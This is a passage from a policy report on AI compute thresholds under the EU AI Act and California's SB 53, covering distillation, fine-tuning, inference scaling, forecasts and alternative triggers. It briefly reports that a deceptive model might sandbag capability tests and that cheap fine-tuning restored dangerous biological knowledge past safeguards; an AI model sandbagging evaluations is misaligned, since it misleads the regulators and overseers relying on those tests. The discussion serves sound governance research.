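OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but that would have taken more time, experiments and high-quality training data. The company was also under pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

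Two published sources suggest that GPT-4.5's training compute was above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pre-training at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶. A model that matched GPT-4.5 with a ninth of the compute would need about 2 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. GPT-5's actual total may be higher than that range, since Epoch AI estimated only that it was less than GPT-4.5's.

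The same problem affects other leading models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute. Based on GPT-4's estimated total, that is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the best models of that period and caught some larger models that were no better than their rivals.

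Some capable models are below the EU's threshold too. The LessWrong post estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. If post-training made up 20% of the DeepSeek model's total compute, as it did for the original R1, the total would still be less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A forum post is weak evidence, but its pre-training estimate is close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the architecture method gives for DeepSeek-V3. The European Commission could still designate either model as posing systemic risk.

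GPT-5 also benefited from computation that no training total includes. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. Much of that compute went to experiments. The Commission does not count experiments that only help researchers learn how to train more efficiently, although those lessons are part of the reason the final run could be smaller.

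### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens the teacher rated almost as likely. The teacher has already extracted patterns from a huge amount of raw text, so the student can learn them with much less compute.

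The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. They must still count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. Suppose a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, writes one trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters:

| Computation | FLOP | Counts toward the student's EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
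| Generating one trillion private tokens | 8.1 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training the student on them | 4.8 × 10²² | Yes |

The student model's total compute is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, although its teacher model used nearly four times the threshold. California's SB 53 does not mention distillation.

Leaving out the teacher's training has a practical justification. One teacher can have hundreds of students, and if each student's total included the teacher's, the law would treat even a very small model as a frontier one. But the student's own total is then a poor measure of how much it learned from the teacher.

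The EU's training threshold might still cover a model that a company distils from one of its own. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell whether a model is new. A student model trained by a different company is easier to classify as new.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, provides an unusually clear measurement of distillation. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes how it worked in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The teacher was the network itself combined with a search program that explored thousands of continuations before each move. After the system had played 25,000 games this way, DeepMind trained the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search favoured. The improved network then guided the search in the next 25,000 games,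 and the cycle repeated.

The network started with random parameters. After 40 days and 4.9 million games, it could play Go at about the level of a human professional without any search, with a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale used for chess and Go players. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Ord is unsure whether repeated rounds of this kind would take a language model nearly as far.

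### The EU's one-third rule

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of an existing model, so the new model keeps most of what the old one learned. A law firm that adapts a general model to legal drafting, for example, pays only for the adjustment, which usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

The European Commission set the threshold at which such a firm takes on a developer's duties at a third of the compute used to train the original model. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original training and the fine-tuning both take about six operations per parameter per token, so a firm that updates every parameter would reach the threshold after fine-tuning on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the number used in the original training.

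If the firm fine-tunes Llama on 10 billion tokens of legal text, it uses about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute used to train the original model, and does not become a provider. Fine-tuning on 6 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38% of the original compute, and would cost about $20 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100 chip-hour. The firm would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission, though its technical documentation would only have to cover its own changes.

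The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed amount would have been easier to exceed with a larger model.

A firm that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The table shows how much difference the fallback could make.

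| Original model | Original training compute (FLOP) | One third of it | Fallback if the firm can't estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The Commission's example with 2.6 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² |

For models above the relevant threshold, the fallback is always stricter than the ordinary rule. It is more than thirty times stricter for DeepSeek-V3, so a modifier's duties could depend heavily on whether the original developer published enough information.

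In principle, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of such a change. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, treats the figure as the condition under which a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission expects the vast majority of developers who build on others' models to fall below it.

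The compute used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's risk. In "Deep Ignorance", O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biological knowledge to models using only about 0.06% of the original training compute. The best existing protections failed after less than a tenth of that amount. A threshold set at a third of the original compute would be about 600 times what the attempt used.

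Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that the rule may also leave nobody obliged to update a model's documentation after a modification below the one-third threshold, even though new data can change the model's biases and risks. The law firm reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for a change it did not make, unless the modified model is sold under the modifier's own name or trademark.

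The one-third test also counts only the compute used for the modification, not the combined total. Another company could therefore fine-tune a model from just below 10²⁵ FLOP to above it without becoming its provider. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its test and describes it as mainly "forward-looking". California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute on top of the original training run, but it sets no comparable fraction for deciding when a modification is large enough to matter.

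### More computation for each answer

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it do more computation on each question. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways to do this. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, in which it can try a method, detect a mistake and start again. In parallel scaling, it produces many separate answers, and software then selects one. Some systems combine the two by developing several lines of reasoning and continuing only the promising ones.

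Parallel attempts can help a great deal if someone can check the answers. If a model writes a working program in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Automatic tests could then find a working program. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the attempts aren't independent and the gain is smaller. Without a way to check the answers, the software can choose the most common one, but that fails when the model usually makes the same error.

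Many instances of a model can also work together on a project. For example, one might plan it while others write parts of it and others look for errors. Ansari points out that a model with modest ability on its own can become a powerful agent when software gives it tools and a lasting memory. Training compute does not measure the part of such a system's capability that comes from the surrounding software.

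AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference can add. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search, with the same parameters and therefore the same training compute. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would expect to score one point in about 200,000 games. The evidence for language models is less dramatic. Ord cites OpenAI's demonstration of o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without its performance levelling off.

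None of the current thresholds covers this computation. The EU counts the computation that goes into generating a model's answers if the developer uses them as private training data, but not if they go to customers.

### Ord's challenge to training thresholds

Ord argued in 2025 that a shift from larger training runs to more inference would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. Unnamed employees at leading companies had reported only modest gains from pre-training well beyond GPT-4's scale, perhaps because good training data was running out. Reasoning models offered another way to improve. If most additional compute went into inference, models could become more capable while their training compute stayed about the same.

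Ord suggests a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fivefold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. In theory, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold could therefore match one trained with far more compute than California's.

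Extra inference can take little compute if it is used for only a few important questions. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times as much inference, each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100 chip at 40% utilisation. But a million such answers would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute used to train the model. Extra inference is therefore most practical for a small number of valuable tasks, which might include some dangerous ones.

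Lawmakers could add inference to the total, but Ord thinks this would change what the law regulates. A training threshold applies to the model itself, while the amount of inference depends on how people use it. One user may ask for a recipe while another uses a month of computing on a single problem. Ord suggests that a law might instead cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if post-training has prepared them to use a lot of inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

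His rule of thumb also has limits. Many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, and a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time or have answers that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and programming, and much less with questions that depend on knowing a fact.

Ord also considers the possibility that companies will use the extra inference in training, to produce better data for the next model. Training compute would then rise again, and he expects it to reach the EU's threshold. In this case, he worries that companies could keep much stronger models to themselves, because he understood the Act to require oversight only after deployment. The European Commission's later guidelines partly address this. Under them, a company may have to submit a notification before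 training finishes, and using a model in internal processes essential to a product or service for others can count as placing it on the market. The guidelines would not necessarily cover a model that a company used only for research.

### Do large training runs still come first?

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that these methods still depend on large training runs. Distillation needs a good teacher model, and both reinforcement learning and extra inference work better on a model that is already capable. A new capability would then usually appear first at a company that had trained very large models, and versions that took less compute to train would follow.

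There is also evidence that larger training runs still improve models. tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much scores rise with pre-training compute. The models came out within eight months of each other, so better methods should account for little of the difference in their scores. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted, or better. It disappointed because developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement, not because additional pre-training no longer improved models.

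Reinforcement learning cannot keep improving models at the same rate with so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for it tenfold every four months. If that compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it reaches 10% after four months and equals pre-training compute after eight. At that point, tripling it doubles total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that total training compute would start to grow quickly again and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but we cannot tell from the release alone whether the prediction about compute was right.

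How much the reply helps depends on what the threshold is for. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, like Heim and Koessler, treats a threshold as a first filter. A regulator told about GPT-4.5 would at least have known to ask OpenAI what it was working on next. But the laws attach most of their duties to particular models, and a company's most capable model is not always the one with the most training compute, as GPT-5 shows. The reply is a better reason to watch the companies behind large training runs than to ignore their smaller models.

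### Once the weights are open

The UK white paper's caveat was about a different gap, in knowing who has access to powerful models once development is open-source. A training report correctly identifies Meta as the developer of Llama 3.1 405B, but anyone who downloads the parameters can also use and alter the model.

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight 80-gigabyte H100s. The owner of those eight chips would not appear in a record of large training runs or of the data centres that can host them.

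Altering a copy is just as hard to see. If a company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, the developer still controls the parameters, and the Commission treats that control as an important factor in deciding who made the modification. With an open-weight model, the person who downloads it has that control. Few people will use a third of the original training compute to modify a model, so few will become providers under EU law. The Commission excuses the original provider only from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment. But the provider can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

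Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This conclusion is based on open models that can run on a personal computer, so even the eight chips may be unnecessary.

The gap looks much larger when measured in compute. The LessWrong post estimates that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both open-weight models. After allowing for the open models' more efficient design and how their developers balanced model size against data, it puts the gap at 70 to 140 times. An official who looked only at training compute would therefore think open models were much further behind than Epoch AI's estimate of less than a year suggests.

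Ord expects heavy use of inference to make open weights less important, because each user would have to pay for the computation. The cost would limit widespread use of the most demanding capabilities, but it would be less of an obstacle for someone who needed only a few answers. It would not restrict abilities that a model has without much inference.

A compute report can still be useful before the weights are public. Officials who learn of a training run while it is under way can ask whether the developer intends to release the weights and what tests it will do first. After the release, neither the developer nor the government can control who has the model.

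## Why does a fixed threshold go out of date?

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold less accurate over time. Companies keep spending more on training, so more models exceed the threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it. Better methods also let developers build models below the threshold with abilities that used to take far more compute, which is a reason to lower it.

### More models above the line

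At the end of 2023, just after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Epoch AI's database of notable models contained four trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By April 2025 the count was about 30. Epoch AI now lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 must be higher.

Even for the 33 models on the list, the compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its figures "high-precision" for only nine of them and speculative for ten. When a company discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI often infers the model's compute from its test scores. In trials on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection-2.5 is on the list, even though its developer's description implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because Epoch AI assumed that it took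 at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, which took 10²⁵.

The number of companies has grown more slowly than the number of models. Twelve developers made all 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator that already knows a company's safety procedures has less to learn from the company's sixth model than from its first, so the regulator's workload doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of models.

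Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds by the end of 2028. They first estimated how fast the total compute used for AI would grow. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a more detailed forecast suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

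Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest used about 90% of the total. The result depends heavily on the largest model's share. If it uses half of all training compute, at most two models can be that large, but if it uses 5%, up to twenty can. They ran the forecast 1,000 times, varying this share between runs, mostly from 5% to 50%.

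The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

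The number of new models that pass a fixed threshold rises every year. The median forecasts are about 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. The American states' higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only delays the problem, since about as many new models are forecast to pass it in 2028 as to pass 10²⁵ in 2026.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts all fell within its 90% ranges. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. Their figures also aren't a count of the models that a law will cover. For instance, some models will be released only in China, and the database leaves out models that were not notable enough.

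Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from investment in the largest training run. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models, if spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, to 528, if it reaches $1 trillion and many more companies train at that scale.

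### Less compute for the same result

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute. Researchers usually express progress in it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Common estimates of this factor are about 3 and about 6. For "catch-up" progress, in which later developers match something a frontier model can already do, estimates range from 16 to 60.

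The estimates differ partly because some track the compute needed to reach a certain prediction error and others track the compute needed to reach a certain test score. Post-training can raise a model's test scores a great deal without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so progress tends to look faster when researchers use test scores.

The result also depends on which models researchers compare. An average over many developers includes those who use compute badly. To measure catch-up progress, researchers instead pick a level of capability and look for the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Unlike the first developer to reach that level, later ones know it is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms therefore comes from distillation or better data.

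DeepSeek-V2 is an example of fast catch-up. It came out about 14 months after GPT-4 and scored higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the science test described earlier. Epoch AI's estimates suggest it used about a twenty-first as much compute, equivalent to the compute needed falling by a factor of roughly 14 a year. But this is one favourable pair of models on one test, and GPT-4's compute figure is uncertain. DeepSeek-V2 was also efficient for its time, and when Epoch AI inferred its compute from its test scores, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

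If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years. The last column of the table shows the compute needed after two years for an ability that at first takes 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ |
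| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 60-fold each year, then by the end of the second year a single H100 chip at 40% utilisation could train a model in under three months that matched one originally trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. That is hard to believe, and such a high rate probably can't last long. But even if the compute needed fell only threefold each year, a model trained in early 2026 with a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold could match one that needed the full amount when the Act was agreed.

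A lawmaker who wants to know the smallest training run that could produce a particular danger needs the catch-up rate, because one efficient developer is enough to produce that danger. The slower rates are better for judging what a typical model of a given size can do.

### Why one number cannot correct both errors

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. If the EU then raised the threshold to 10²⁶, 81 of them would still be covered and 84 would not. But those 84 would all have used more compute than the 10²⁵ threshold set in 2023, and most would have been trained with better methods than the models of that year. If the 2023 models were dangerous enough to regulate, most of the 84 would be too.

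The alternative is to lower the threshold so that it keeps covering the abilities of 2023. If the compute needed for those abilities falls 3-fold each year, it falls 243-fold in five years, which would put the threshold at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. This is below the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP. The Commission would have to deal with hundreds of developers, including universities and small companies, and most of their models could do only what many others already could.

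The regulator's response should therefore depend on whether the law targets a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act targets the most advanced models, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. If the drafters had meant the most advanced models of 2023, they could have named the date. On this reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6 times a year, so a threshold set at the frontier would be a tenth of the frontier level after about 18 months.

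One good reason for the threshold to follow the frontier is that nobody yet knows what the newest models can do. Officials may also learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, and can then raise the threshold without much risk. But an older model does not become safe just because newer ones surpass it, since a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so when it is no longer among the top ten.

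Heim and Koessler add that gains in algorithmic efficiency only limit how fast the threshold might have to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, the threshold can fall more slowly or stay where it is.

Cheaper chips let more companies afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but they do not change what such a model can do. Heim and Koessler point out that if regulators raise the threshold only to spare those companies the cost of compliance, the regulators accept more risk in return. The AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to revise the threshold but does not specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered in response.

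### A threshold that follows the largest model

Regulators can keep a threshold current by defining it relative to the largest known training run. Epoch AI does something similar in its own data, where a "frontier" model is one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. Kumar and Manning describe a version for regulators in which the regulator would look up the largest model so far at the start of each quarter. New models trained that quarter would be covered if they used at least a tenth as much compute.

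The median forecast is that this rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, barely changing over that period, though the ranges run from 6 to 35. Covering only models within a factor of about three of the largest in training compute would cut the number to between six and eight. A regulator could plan its staffing around these figures.

The rule would have worked less well than these averages suggest. On Epoch AI's figures, the largest model at the start of 2025 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5.0 × 10²⁴. Then xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that one company's decision would have raised the threshold about ninefold from the next quarter, to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP), which was among the best models of its time, would no longer have been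 covered.

The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest training run used. Estimates for GPT-4.5 range from Epoch AI's 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used. If the second figure were right, the threshold would have risen to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 would have exceeded it among the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure. A regulator with the power to demand compute figures could avoid basing the threshold on a wrong estimate, at least for developers under its authority.

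A relative threshold would also make planning harder for developers, because it would depend on their rivals. A company that plans a training run a year ahead cannot know how large a model a competitor will release in the meantime. The threshold would usually have risen by then, which could only relieve the company of duties. But a relative threshold does not account for small models that become more capable through better methods, and more of them would fall below it as frontier models grow.

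### Ways to revise the number

Legislatures can instead set a fixed number and give someone the power to change it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. This is much faster than amending the AI Act itself, but the Act has no formula or timetable for updating the thresholds, as Ansari notes, so the Commission has a lot of room to decide that a change isn't yet necessary.

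California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes. The department can't change the compute threshold itself, because that requires the legislature to pass a new law and the governor to sign it.

An expiry date puts more pressure on officials to act. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, nearly had one. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was to apply until the start of 2027, when a state agency would replace it with a new figure. If the agency missed that date, the old figure would stay in force until the agency set a new one. Without that fallback, a delay would have left the law with no threshold, which its opponents might have welcomed.

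| Method | Who changes the number | If nobody acts | What developers can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Old number stays | The number, but not when it will change |
| Yearly review (California) | The legislature, after a recommendation | Old number stays | The number, with a warning before any change |
| Relative threshold | Nobody, once the formula is set | Number changes anyway | The formula, but not the number |
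| Expiry date | An agency or the legislature | Threshold lapses, unless there is a fallback | The date, but not the next number |

Heim and Koessler suggested that officials should check at least every couple of months whether Executive Order 14110's thresholds needed updating. California's review happens only once a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls that much between California's reviews. Officials can review the evidence often without changing the threshold often, which is probably better because a company needs the threshold to stay the same long enough to plan and finish a training run.

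Much of the conflict with legal certainty comes from changing the rules for models already in training. A regulator could avoid this by applying a lower threshold only to runs that begin after a set date, but that would exempt any dangerous model that a company had already started training. The UK's "dynamic thresholds" raised the same difficulty. Raising a threshold is easier, since no company has to do more than it planned, but companies that have already paid to comply may feel they wasted their money.

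Automatic formulas have one political advantage because there is no official to lobby, but their errors also take effect automatically, as the Grok-3 example shows. Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators adjust even a threshold that moves by itself.

### Pressure on the EU's threshold

Before the Commission could enforce the EU's threshold, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari. The increase would match the American states' figure. Among the models for which Epoch AI's list gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would clearly or probably exceed the new threshold.

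Industry also wants the threshold raised. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the AI Act and delay parts of it. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but complained that the package had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). CCIA has an interest in lighter rules, but it was asking for much the same thing as the independent experts. A higher threshold would most help companies with models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, since the largest models would be covered either way.

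LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year, on the basis of an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The original MLex report, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), adds that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. This is unfortunate if the threshold rises, because designation lets the Commission cover a capable model that falls below it.

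Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not promised to do so, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Omnibus became law in July 2026, and the National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original timetable.

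The Commission began enforcing the rules in August 2026 with the threshold negotiators had chosen in 2023, 10²⁵ FLOP, which was still in place in December. California's threshold was still 10²⁶ FLOP, and the first yearly recommendations were due within weeks.

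## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold?

Changing the number in a compute threshold does little to cover models whose danger is largely unrelated to compute. For those, lawmakers need a different trigger or a second one. The main candidates are tests of a model's capabilities, estimates of its risk, its number of users, its training cost, and its developer's revenue or research spending.

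An ideal trigger would let officials know before training, or at least before release, whether a model met it. It would also be easy to establish, hard for the developer to manipulate and closely related to harm. Training compute can be known early and is easy to establish. It is also fairly hard to manipulate, but it is poorly related to harm. Triggers that track harm more closely tend to do worse on the other three criteria.

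### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put such thresholds in their safety policies by the time Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The paper calls capability a better proxy for risk than training compute, but an imperfect one.

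Bommasani and colleagues compare capability thresholds to the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. But nobody can measure a model's abilities as precisely as a laboratory can measure lead. Heim and Koessler point out that a small change in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answer, and that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

Testers also need a model to test, so officials who want a developer to protect a model from theft during training can't wait for the final test results. Some researchers have tried to forecast capabilities before training, but their forecasts disagree widely.

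Even after a model is finished, its test results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it selected. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. These features preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

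| Reasoning effort | Score with standard harness | Score with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model therefore scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score. If a law had applied to models that scored above 70%, the harness would have determined whether it covered Astra. These games don't measure danger, but tests of hacking or laboratory skills could have the same problem.

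OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage then widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the standard harness. A regulator could make the same mistake when comparing models from two rival companies. Testing under identical conditions makes a comparison fair, but a regulator who wants to know the worst a model can do should test it with the best tools available, because users will have them too.

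A developer that wants a low score can choose easy tests or make little effort. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a company has a reason not to look for one. This matters because the public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

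Some still want the law to define frontier models by capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, suggests that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition that can be updated and is based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This is partly to keep legal definitions from diverging further. An expert body could update such a definition faster than a legislature could, but it would need a way to decide which of thousands of models to test.

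### Estimating the risk itself

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a law might require that a model not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a certain amount. A risk threshold is the only trigger that measures what lawmakers care about. It also lets them treat different dangers consistently, because they can measure the harm from cyberattacks and pandemics in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

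Other industries already set limits on risk directly. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But aviation has good accident statistics, whereas Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data on past AI incidents. The knowledge needed to estimate AI risk is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

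One way to improve an estimate is to split an attack into steps and have separate experts assess each one. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming a plan, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each step without AI and a 40% chance with it. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to 1.02% (0.4⁵), an increase of 0.78 percentage points.

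If the experts had instead put the chance with AI at 35% for each step, the increase would be only 0.28 points. With a legal limit of 0.5 points, the model would fail at 40% and pass at 35%. These numbers are invented, but nobody can reliably tell 35% from 40% for an event that has hardly ever happened. A company that wanted to pass could honestly choose the lower figure, which is why Koessler and colleagues want outside assessors and regulators who check the estimates.

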